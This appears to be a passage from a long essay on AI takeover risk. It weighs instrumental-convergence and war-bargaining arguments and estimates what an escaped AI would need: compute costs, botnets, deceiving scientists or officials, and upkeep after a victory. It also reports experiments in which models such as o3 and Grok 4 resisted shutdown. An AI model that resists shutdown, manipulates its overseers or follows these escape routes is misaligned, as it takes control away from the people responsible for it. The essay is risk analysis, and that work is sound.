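Thorstad shows how much the argument depends on how outcomes are counted. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of connected states that the machine can never leave, in each of which it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has sixteen states in the small example, and the machine can settle in any of them, it has twenty possible favourites, sixteen of them harmless, so it ends up in Dreamland in four cases out of five. If that is a real prediction, developers have an easy remedy, which is to add a Dreamland. If it isn't, because any sensible machine would regard sixteen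 ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting outcomes does not predict behaviour in the original example either.

This seems a fair criticism of using the theorem as a forecast. The theorem still gives a reason to worry about a machine whose goals nobody has managed to shape, because in the real world a machine that keeps running can reach many outcomes that differ in ways that might matter to its goals.

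### Useful things that nobody pursues

Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would be useful to a machine, that the machine would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity. He illustrates the difference with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He would not rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Only the third claim, if true, means that a machine would have a motive for a takeover, and Thorstad thinks that neither the theorem nor the usual informal arguments establish it. A machine that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no reason to seize power.

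Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. Countries seek power, but a country can do so without wanting to obliterate all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligence, Sia, whose desires are random. He finds that, for any two options, it is as likely to be rational for her to prefer one as the other. If Sia only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve her mind would delay the delivery. Gallow compares this to his own case. Being a billionaire would help him, but he isn't trying to become one because he would rather have the time.

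Gallow does find some biases when Sia has more than two options or makes several choices in a row. She leans towards actions that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. An example shows why she leaves less to chance. Suppose two of her options each lead to a definite outcome and a third is a coin flip between two other outcomes. The value of the coin flip is the average of two random values, so it is less likely to be very good or very bad. If her values follow a bell curve, she will choose the coin flip about 30 percent of the time and each of the others about 35 percent of the time. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or gathering resources. A machine that expected to disrupt the world might even leave less to chance by shutting down.

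Staying on wins in four cases out of five because of the preference for more choices later. Gallow and Turner therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how to describe it. Gallow denies that having more choices is the same as having power in the ordinary sense, and he lets Sia care about how she reaches an outcome as well as the outcome itself. A machine that disliked fighting its operators might accept shutdown even if it would enjoy the alternatives.

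Thorstad also doubts that random values are a good model of a trained machine. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, but his upbringing made decent values likely. He expects training to do the same for capable machines. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up its research. This is weak evidence, because a system can give the right answer to a hypothetical question and still behave differently when it has a task to finish, which only experiments on behaviour can test.

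### When almost all power is within reach

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, partly defends the thesis that they would. He thinks that earlier theorems assume too much about either the machine's goals or its surroundings, so he uses decision trees in which the machine can have any ranking of the final outcomes. Power is useful for most goals in this setting, but we often can't use this to predict what a machine will do, because many options cannot be ranked by how much power they give.

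For example, a chip factory would help a machine that wants to do calculations, and a television network would help one that wants to change people's minds. An observer who doesn't know the machine's goals cannot say which it would choose. But control of the whole economy includes both, so it would suit either machine. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

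This answers part of Gallow's objection, because the milk errand is an ordinary decision, unlike a takeover. It also means that good behaviour in ordinary decisions is little evidence of how a machine would act if it could take over, which is the case that matters most. No test can safely create that case, because it would have to offer the machine real control of the world. Tarsney thinks catastrophe would follow only if the tendency were also difficult to train out of a machine, and he is unsure whether it will be.

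### Human override as a cost

Clark argues that a machine doesn't need random goals, or even bad ones, to object to human control. Suppose its goal takes ten years to reach, and each year people have a 2 percent chance of cancelling the project. The machine then has about an 18 percent chance of never reaching its goal. Whatever the goal, the machine would do better if people were less likely to intervene, provided it is sure of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected.

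This applies even to a machine that wants people to flourish. It would not kill them, because that would defeat its purpose, but it might make sure nobody ever used the off switch. Suppose 1,000 officials can stop the machine, and it values the welfare of eight billion people equally. Even if it ruined those officials' lives in order to manipulate them, it would remove an 18 percent risk and lose only one part in eight million of what it values.

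The calculation fails for a machine that considers manipulation wrong in itself, and not only because it reduces people's welfare. It also fails for a machine that is unsure what it ought to do. Such a machine would want people to be able to stop it, because their choice to do so could be evidence that it had made a mistake. Clark accepts this exception and presents his argument as one about incentives. He concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive, but not its strength, isn't enough to predict what the machine will do. His argument is most useful against the belief that good intentions are enough, since a machine with good intentions could still be very confident.

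### Machines with many values

Heylighen thinks an intelligent machine would need many values rather than one overriding goal. Evolution gave animals values that often conflict, such as hunger, fear and affection, and different situations activate different ones. In his view, a machine would need a similar mix to notice what is relevant, because no computer can examine every possible plan. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns could unfold in roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A machine that set out to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to deal with hurricanes, rust and termites as well as people, and could never finish listing such obstacles. Language models avoid this problem by learning from human writing which next steps are plausible, and they absorb human values in the process.

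Heylighen is probably right that a machine trained on human writing will not have a single simple goal. But a planner can be effective without examining everything, as chess programs are. Human conquerors had many conflicting values, and they overthrew governments without listing every possible obstacle. Having many values restrains a machine only if some of them count against taking control and are strong enough to outweigh the others. Heylighen also warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to exploit loopholes. Commercial pressure for results could therefore weaken the restraint he relies on.

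Researchers have also designed exceptions to instrumental convergence. In 2020, Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter described an "unambitious" agent that would have no reason to seek power in the outside world. It works in a sealed room with a human operator and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens, so nothing it arranged outside could improve its score. Clark mentions another approach, by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which leaves gaps in an agent's preferences so that arguments like Clark's do not apply. These designs show that a capable machine need not want power, but companies may not build machines that way. For example, a firm that wants an AI to run its supply chain cannot keep it in a sealed room.

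### Wanting power without going to war

Even a machine that wanted power might not fight for it, because war destroys resources. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) describe how scholars of international relations once saw war as a pursuit of victory but came to see it as a failure of bargaining. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this theory to humans and machines of roughly human-level power. He starts from the premise that most conflicts do not end in war, and he uses a model from the political scientist James Fearon.

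Suppose that humans and a machine are competing for a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's resources. If they fight, the machine has a 0.7 chance of winning everything, and each side loses 0.1 from the war. Fighting is therefore worth 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 to the machine and 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to humans. These add up to 0.8, because the war destroys 0.2. Both sides would do better than fighting under any agreement that gives the machine between 0.6 and 0.8 of the prize and humans the rest.

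A machine that obtained three quarters of the world's resources by negotiation might be able to overrule humans on everything important, which would be a takeover without a war. The model covers when the two sides would fight, but not whether humans would like the settlement.

Goldstein's analysis also assumes that humans and the machine are fairly evenly matched. Suppose the machine had a 99% chance of winning and would lose only 0.1% of what is at stake by fighting. It would then accept no less than 98.9%, leaving humans at most 1.1%. For this reason, Goldstein excludes machines that are dramatically stronger than humans, and compares such a conflict to people stepping on anthills. His analysis therefore applies to the period before a superintelligence exists, or to one that is still short of hardware and allies.

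### How bargains fail

The agreement also has to last. Suppose the machine is improving, and its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.7 to 0.95.

| | Now | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of winning | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Value of fighting to the machine | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Value of fighting to humans | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Most that humans can get by agreement | 0.4 | 0.15 |

The machine could promise today that humans will always keep 0.3. But once it is stronger, it can demand at least 0.85, because that is what it would get by fighting. Humans can then expect at most 0.15, less than the 0.2 they would get by fighting now. So they have a reason to strike first, even though both sides would be better off if the machine could keep its promise. The machine can work this out too, which gives it a reason to attack before they do.

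Humans have this reason to strike first whenever the machine's chance of winning will rise by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Here the rise is 0.25 and the costs are 0.2. If the machine's chance were going to rise only to 0.88, humans could still get up to 0.22 later, so waiting would be better. Goldstein expects large shifts to be common with AI because capabilities grow with data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AI systems may improve themselves.

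Bostrom describes a possible solution in which a machine changes its own final goals so that it wants to keep its agreements, and lets others verify the change. This would work if people could reliably read a machine's goals, but Goldstein regards the difficulty of interpreting AI systems as another cause of war.

That difficulty matters because the two sides may disagree about who would win. Suppose the machine puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while humans put the machine's chance at 0.4. The machine will insist on at least 0.6, and humans, who put their own chance at 0.6, will insist on at least 0.5. Their demands total 1.1 of a prize worth 1, so no agreement is possible. Human states often have past wars to judge by, but nobody has fought a war against machines. A machine may also be unable to prove its strength without losing it. If it showed that it could break into a power grid, engineers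 would repair the weakness.

Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can sometimes agree to spare each other's cities or treat prisoners well, because each side has cities and soldiers to protect. A machine might have neither, and would then have nothing similar to offer in return.

### Skynet's operators and Svedic's warning

Under the bargaining model, Skynet's operators look less foolish for trying to switch it off than they do in *Terminator 2*. If they expected Skynet to become much stronger, waiting would have left them in a worse position. Their mistake was trying after they had given it the missiles. Skynet would get nothing if it were switched off, whereas fighting is worth 0.6 to it in the example. Even if a nuclear war reduced Skynet's payoff by 0.5 instead of 0.1, it would still get 0.2.

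Disarming a machine that can already fight back is dangerous for the same reason as letting it grow, which is that the side losing power can't trust the other to keep a deal. Suppose that Skynet's operators had taken a gentler approach and offered to keep it running if it gave up the missiles, and that this would have cut its chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.1. Humans could then insist on at least 0.8 of the prize, leaving Skynet at most 0.2. Skynet would have had no reason to trust them not to switch it off the following week.

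Svedic expects conflict mainly if humans provoke a superintelligence by trying to control it. The film seems to support this view. But a machine would resent or resist control only if control got in the way of something it wanted, so his warning depends on instrumental convergence. If LeCun is right and a machine would not mind being controlled, trying to control it would not provoke it.

Timing also matters, because a machine without weapons or copies of itself cannot retaliate when people limit its abilities. Two of Goldstein's proposals for preventing war, measuring what AI systems can do and capping increases in their capabilities, are forms of control. They work by preventing the disagreements and shifts in power that cause bargains to fail. Leaving a machine alone to grow would avoid a quarrel now but give people a stronger reason to attack it later. Svedic's warning therefore seems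 to hold for late, sudden attempts to take back control, but not for control in general.

### Mutual benefit and its limits

A more hopeful argument is that humans and machines would have too much to gain from each other to fight. A machine needs chips, electricity and repairs, and for some time people will provide them. Suppose peaceful cooperation raises the value of the prize from 1 to 1.3, and a war would destroy the extra 0.3. Even after the machine's chance of winning has risen to 0.95, it can insist on only 0.85, which leaves up to 0.45 for humans. They would get only 0.2 by fighting now, so they no longer have a reason to strike first. In this example, an extra 0.05 would be enough to remove that reason.

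But the extra value depends on people doing something the machine cannot do more cheaply itself. Once robots can build chip factories and maintain power stations, the 0.3 may shrink towards zero, leaving humans with at most 0.15 again. If people can foresee this, cooperation today will not reassure them.

History has examples of both war and peace between unequal powers. Germany invaded Luxembourg in 1914, even though Luxembourg belonged to a German customs union, and invaded again in 1940. The two countries have been at peace since 1945, although Germany is still far larger. They traded before the First World War as they do today, but both now belong to alliances and are bound by courts that make promises easier to keep, and Germany would lose a great deal by breaking its promises.

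Goldstein would like something similar for machines. He suggests letting AI systems take part in democratic politics, as citizens of existing countries or of their own state, and possibly giving them territory. This could give a machine something to lose in a conflict, and so a reason to settle disputes peacefully. It would also give machines votes, property and a lawful way to gain power over people, so it might prevent a war because machines would not need to fight for power.

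## What an escaped AI would need in order to seize control

Goldstein's bargaining model takes the machine's chance of winning a war as given. An AI that had just escaped its developer would start with a very small chance, because it would own no computers, factories or weapons. It would need computers to run on, a way to spread faster than people could remove it, and weapons or people willing to act for it. If it won, it would need somebody to keep the power stations and chip factories running.

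### Computing power

A large language model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 1,000 gigabytes. A home computer might have 16 gigabytes of working memory. It could keep the file on a large disk, but the model writes in fragments of about a word, and the computer may have to read the whole file to produce each one. At 5 gigabytes a second, that would take more than three minutes per fragment. Many recent models use only a small part of their weights at a time, which might cut this to ten seconds.

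Data centres avoid the problem with accelerators, chips that do many calculations at once and have their own very fast memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory and can read all of it about 40 times a second. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes, enough for a compressed version of the trillion-weight model.

An escaped AI could try to divide itself among hijacked home computers. If it took up about 1,000 gigabytes and each computer held 16, it would need 63 computers. Every fragment of text would have to pass through all 63 in turn, which would take about two seconds at 30 milliseconds per step. A long task might require a million fragments, which would take more than three weeks, and the work would be interrupted when owners turned their computers off at night.

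Suppose the AI wants to run 1,000 copies of itself in a data centre, each on eight accelerators, for a total of 8,000. Each accelerator draws a little over a kilowatt, including its share of the power for the server and cooling, so together they use more than 8 megawatts, about as much as 7,000 American homes. At $2 per accelerator-hour, running them for a year costs about $140 million.

Most current rental prices are higher than $2 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts H100 transactions at $2.74 and the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices of $9.52 for Nvidia's newer B200 and $10.85 for its B300. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November median of $5.45 for a group of recent chips that includes some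 cheaper ones.

| Accelerator | Price per hour | Cost of 8,000 for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | $2.00 | $140 million |
| H100, actual transactions | $2.74 | $192 million |
| H100, median advertised | $3.53 | $247 million |
| Recent chips, median advertised | $5.45 | $382 million |
| B200 | $9.52 | $667 million |
| B300 | $10.85 | $760 million |

These prices change quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an investment firm's estimate that B200 rents had risen 120 percent since January. The newer chips have more memory, so the trillion-weight model would fit on four B300s, which would halve the last figure in the table.

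The total depends more on other assumptions than on the price. One server can work on many tasks at once with a single copy of the weights. If 50 agents shared each server, 1,000 agents would need only 160 accelerators, which would cost $2.8 million a year at the original price. Smaller models would also cost less. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) used freely available models that run on a single older accelerator for $1 to $2 an hour, so 1,000 separate copies would cost $9 million to $18 million a year. Those models are much weaker than a superintelligence would be. The total could also be higher, because a superintelligence might not fit on eight accelerators, and a serious attempt to seize control might take far more than 1,000 copies.

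Money alone would probably not stop a very capable machine. Running a copy on eight H100s costs about $22 an hour at the transaction price, and a machine that could do skilled office work day and night might earn more than that. Getting the chips unnoticed looks harder. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to rent cloud computers. Chips are also scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* likens renting a cluster of accelerators to buying drugs. An AI could steal computing time instead, but a data centre's owner has a good chance of noticing when thousands of expensive chips are running somebody else's work.

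It would also have to keep setting up new copies as people found the old ones. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) weighs two 2025 studies of this ability and finds that neither shows an AI keeping this up without human help.

### Control of the internet

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". In a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO just issued his biggest AI warning yet*, he worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked devices under one party's control). He had in mind the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. He thinks a more skilled swarm with similar misalignment could have done catastrophic damage, and that an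 internet takeover could cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

Several computer scientists doubt that anyone could take over the whole internet. In CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?*, Vishal Misra of Columbia University points out that the internet joins many separate networks through millions of routers, which come from different manufacturers and run different operating systems. "There is no central switch to flip," he says. The internet's designers also meant it to survive the loss of any part.

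Misra's argument is strong against a plan to seize every router. But a network designed to keep traffic flowing when parts fail will also carry an intruder's traffic, and many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In July 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel says a swarm would have to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect.

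John Thickstun of Cornell University points out that AI agents would have to get hold of advanced chips, whose supply and export are limited, and he thinks they would need human help to get many more. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet costs little to run once it has infected its devices, whereas an AI swarm needs a model and computers to run it. Lee calls this a "leash we've never had on a botnet". A company can cut off a swarm that uses its commercial model, and a swarm that uses a free model must still find the computing power.

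A shortage of accelerators may limit an escaped AI less than it seems, because the devices it hijacked would not have to run the AI themselves. They could run small, conventional programs that receive instructions from a model in a few data centres. The shortage would then limit how much planning the AI could do more than how many devices it could control. But defenders could cut off new instructions to the devices by shutting down those data centres.

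Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify asks what "take over" would mean in practice. A loss of hundreds of billions of dollars would be huge, but it is well under 1 percent of what the world produces in a year, and people could still repair the damage and decide what to do next. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to keep it while engineers replaced equipment and restored backups. It couldn't simply shut down the network, because that would cut its copies off from one another and from any people working for them.

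Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, worries more about an out-of-control AI causing an industrial disaster. He suggests that an AI told to test a system's security might do so by breaking the system, because it lacks the common sense to infer what its instructions leave unstated. Such an accident seems more likely than a takeover of the internet, since the AI wouldn't need to plan a conquest or stay hidden for long.

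### Nuclear weapons, disease and greenhouse gases

In 2025, RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, published a study of whether an AI could wipe out humanity. Michael Vermeer, who led it, describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They did not consider whether an AI would want to kill everyone.

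*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report, concludes that nuclear weapons would probably not be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions to reach them all. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all the farmland.

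The team took engineered disease more seriously. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To kill everyone, the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

The greenhouse gas scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but producing that much gas would take a large industry, which would have to escape international monitoring. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers found it unclear how AI would help bring this about.

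Vermeer's team lists four things an AI would need in any of these cases: the aim of causing extinction, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and a way to carry on without humans. They expect the attempt to fail if any of the four is missing.

For the Skynet scenario, the finding on nuclear command matters more than the finding on extinction. The Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* reports that RAND concluded AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because the command systems have strict safeguards. RAND considers three ways this could change. A government could deliberately give AI a part in nuclear decisions. An AI could deceive the people who make those decisions, using political disinformation or false technical data. Or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the systems,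 if AI were already part of the decision chain and the safeguards had weakened.

In a CNN story republished by Scripps News, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear facilities have no connection to the public internet. Her example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment and had to enter on a USB drive. Stuxnet also shows that an attacker can get past this isolation by getting a person to carry in a drive.

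False data was dangerous before modern AI. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. A human check like his protects people from a faulty machine only if the human has reason to doubt the machine. In *Terminator 2*, Congress removes the human check by law, which is the first of RAND's three possibilities.

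*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that seizing control takes far less than killing everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 percent of the country's nine million inhabitants. Once in control, an AI could cause extinction by any method and as slowly as it liked.

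The reply is right that a takeover requires much less than the extinction RAND considered. A nuclear war that left a billion survivors would not count as extinction, but it might leave nobody able to resist a machine. The Dutch example is less convincing because the bombing came after four days of fighting, when a German army was already in the country to accept and enforce the surrender. An AI without soldiers or robots would have to rule by threats alone. It could threaten to cut off a city's electricity, for example, but that would work only until engineers found a way to run the grid without the AI.

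The reply also objects that a superintelligence would not be limited to the three methods RAND studied. This is true, but a reader who commented on the reply asked for an example of another method. The reply's own suggestions, such as hiring people with stolen money and manipulating what the public believes, are ways to gain helpers, so they bear on RAND's requirement that the AI persuade people to act for it.

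### Getting people to help

Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University and has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could turn a design for a dangerous virus into a real one. He told CNN that laboratory work is like building a Lego model without instructions. The order, timing and surroundings all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can make the model collapse. If this work were easy, he says, designing drugs would be too. Blueprints for chemical weapons are already on the internet, and he credits laws, police and controls on supplies with keeping the weapons rare.

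Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts about AI, argues that an escaped AI could leave the laboratory work to people. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, and Larsen can easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking someone into making and releasing a virus.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also dispute part of Xing's objection. They think safety assessments rely too heavily on the idea that written instructions cannot replace hands-on skill.

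Larsen's answer deals with the machine's lack of hands better than with the controls on supplies. A deceived scientist must still order materials from companies that ask questions, and colleagues or safety officers might notice the work. More helpers also mean more chances of discovery. If a plan needs 20 people, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of becoming suspicious and reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 12 percent. A superintelligence would presumably choose its helpers carefully and tell each of them very little, but people could use AI systems to look for such plots.

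Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies risks to humanity's survival, extends Larsen's point about laboratories to takeovers. He calls it a misconception that an AI would need robots to seize control. The people who did the most harm in history gained control of large parts of the world by using words to convince others, not by being the physically strongest. An AI with internet access could spread backup copies of itself, raise money by hacking or blackmail, and persuade people on a large scale.

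Ord is right that a conqueror can get other people to act for him. But dictators had followers who knew whom they were following and expected to benefit from the victory. An escaped AI would have to pose as a human, which gets harder as the number of helpers grows, or find people willing to knowingly serve a machine. Some people probably would, for money or from conviction. But it would be hard to secretly recruit enough of them to defeat a state, so an AI that relied on persuasion would have good reason to seek power through a government that already had an army.

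### Upkeep after a victory

RAND's researchers point out that if an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it runs on would almost certainly shut down. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs. Chip factories need ultrapure chemicals, precise lenses and spare parts from many countries, and thousands of people who know how to use them.

Electricity would fail long before the supply of chips ran out. Suppose an AI took over five million accelerators, needed only 8,000 at a time, and lost a tenth of those remaining each year. It would have enough for about 60 years. But most data centres store only enough diesel to last a few days without the grid. To supply 8 megawatts day and night from sunlight, the AI would need many batteries and a solar farm with a peak output of about 40 megawatts. Solar farms of that size already exist. A small group of machines could therefore outlast the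 power grid if people or robots cleaned the panels and replaced failed parts, which would require much less than an industrial economy.

The simplest way for an AI to keep its infrastructure running would be to keep people alive to maintain it. Dutch engineers went on running Dutch power stations after the Netherlands surrendered, and an AI in control of a country could likewise pay or threaten its workers. The need for upkeep is therefore a good reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people early, but a weaker reason to doubt that it could take over. Workers would still have some power, since they could bargain by threatening to shut down power stations the AI depended on. If they could use this to overrule the AI on important matters, its takeover would be incomplete.

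Advanced robots would remove that power. Soares told CNN that robots able to build energy infrastructure, factories and more robots would be, in a sense, "a new mechanical life form". He expects people to pass the point of no return without noticing it. If they then wanted to turn the AIs off, the AIs could kill them instead.

No robots can yet do every job needed to make another robot, from mining to chipmaking, and Tesla has repeatedly missed its own dates for selling its humanoid robot, Optimus. How much warning people would get depends on how fast such robots multiplied. Suppose there were 10,000 of them. If their number doubled every year, they would reach a billion in about 17 years. If it doubled every three months, they would take about four years. Either way, people would be able to see the first factories, and would have built them because the robots were useful.

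### Two written scenarios and the film

Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the next few years of AI, in April 2025. In the worse of its two endings, a fictional American company finds signs that its best model is misaligned, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The model designs a successor loyal to the model instead of the company. Officials come to rely on the successor's advice, and the two countries rush to build robot factories because each fears the other. In 2030, once the robots can run the economy, the AIs kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

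Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, sets up a copy of itself that its developer does not know about. It makes money and recruits people, many of whom don't know who they are working for. It then releases a disease that causes cancer. The survivors depend on AI to treat them, so they give it more computers and let robots take over work that too few people are left to do. Humanity dies out later, after Sable has developed technology that lets it manage without people.

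| | *Terminator 2* | *AI 2027*, worse ending | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the AI gets free of control | Its operators try to shut it down too late | People trust it and put it to use | It runs a secret copy |
| Where its power comes from | A law that puts it in charge of the missiles | Advice to governments, then robot factories | Money, unwitting helpers, then a dependent public |
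| When it attacks | As soon as people try to switch it off | Once robots can replace people | Early, but it leaves enough people to work |
| Who does the upkeep | Automated factories | Robots | People, and later robots |

Both written scenarios cover how an AI would keep its machines running more carefully than the film does. Skynet starts a nuclear war in 1997, when nearly all the world's factories and power stations need human workers, and the only explanation in the first film is that automated factories built its war machines. The AIs in *AI 2027* wait until they no longer need people, and Sable keeps people working until it no longer needs them.

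The worse ending of *AI 2027* is mostly an influence scenario. The AI gains its position because a company and a government find its advice useful, and by the time it attacks, humans can no longer stop it.

The "Rogue Replication Timeline", a variant of *AI 2027* on the AI Alignment Forum, is closer to the later *Terminator* films. Self-replicating AIs appear in mid-2026 and number about 100,000 by November, with 70 percent of them earning money. If each needed eight accelerators at $2 an hour per accelerator, together they would cost $14 billion a year and use more than 800 megawatts. If each ran on a single older chip, the total would be between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion a year. The AIs might just be able to pay the smaller bill, but they would have to find 100,000 spare accelerators during a shortage.

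### Vivid detail and many routes

Stories like these can make a takeover seem more likely than it is. Each detail helps readers picture what happens, and people tend to judge what they can picture as likely. But adding a detail can never make a story more probable, because the longer story is true only if the shorter one is also true. The probabilities multiply, as they do for the steps of the Skynet scenario, so a story with ten details that are each 80 percent likely has about an 11 percent chance of being true.

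Even professional forecasters make this mistake. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave a probability more than three times as high, even though its scenario required an invasion in addition to the same break in relations.

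People who worry about a takeover reply that there may be many routes to one, though they don't expect any particular route to be taken. If there were 100 routes, each with a 0.2 percent chance, and no two could happen together, the total chance of a takeover by one of them would be 20 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point with chess, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur even though nobody can predict which moves it will make. Soares told CNN that the AI he worries about would not need to take anyone's nuclear weapons, because it could start from almost nothing and make its own.

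Xing calls such appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", and wants a chain of physical evidence before anyone makes laws based on them. The chess comparison also leaves out that both players start with the same pieces. Even Stockfish would lose to a competent opponent if it began without its queen and rooks. An escaped AI would start with almost no resources, while people would control the power stations, chip factories and armies.

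The routes also share requirements. If every route needs an AI that wants to take control, and the chance of anyone building one is 10 percent, then the routes' combined chance cannot exceed 10 percent, however many there are. The 0.2 percent figures would have to be too high. The reply is therefore stronger for details that can vary between routes, such as the choice of weapon, than for needs that nearly all of them share, such as computing power and upkeep.

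Khlaaf complains that nobody can prove predictions of extinction right or wrong. That is largely true of a plan no human has thought of, but people can investigate the requirements that different plans for seizing control share. A cloud company could hire testers to see whether an AI can rent 8,000 accelerators under a false identity, and an engineer can check whether robots can keep a power station running for a year without human help.

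## Experiments on what present AI systems try to do and can do

Researchers already test AI systems for some of the behavior and skills a takeover would require. Some experiments give a system a reason to resist its operators and record how often it does so. Others measure skills, such as copying a program to another computer or breaking into a network. The two kinds of results need to be considered together, because a machine poses a serious threat to its operators only if it would try to escape and could succeed.

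### Whether models let people switch them off

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might evade human control, ran the best-known shutdown test. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes how Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems to request and solve one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

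In those runs, the prompt asked the models to finish the problems but did not ask them to accept shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to accept shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs after the researchers explained that it should shut down even if this interrupted its work. Its resistance fell to 2 percent only when the instruction ranked shutdown above "literally any other instruction." *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports more than 100,000 trials in total and resistance as high as 97 percent despite instructions not to interfere. The 97 percent figure is well above Thorstad's figures for the same kind of instruction, so it presumably comes from another version of the prompt.

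Researchers at Google DeepMind then clarified the request by telling three leading models that they could comply by continuing to request problems, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the researchers explained that the shutdown was happening because the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this.

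Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from Palisade's results. The models were solving maths problems, so continuing would have done no harm, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for most of the other models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance. He is right that a model that won't stop solving maths problems might still stop if it were about to kill someone. But the fact that one model accounted for most of the resistance is less reassuring, because a company had released that model to the public.

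### A larger test in 2026

An agent may ignore a shutdown request because it cannot verify that the request is genuine. Companies train agents to ignore instructions that strangers plant in web pages and files, which could include "stop work immediately." In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave models a tool for checking a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

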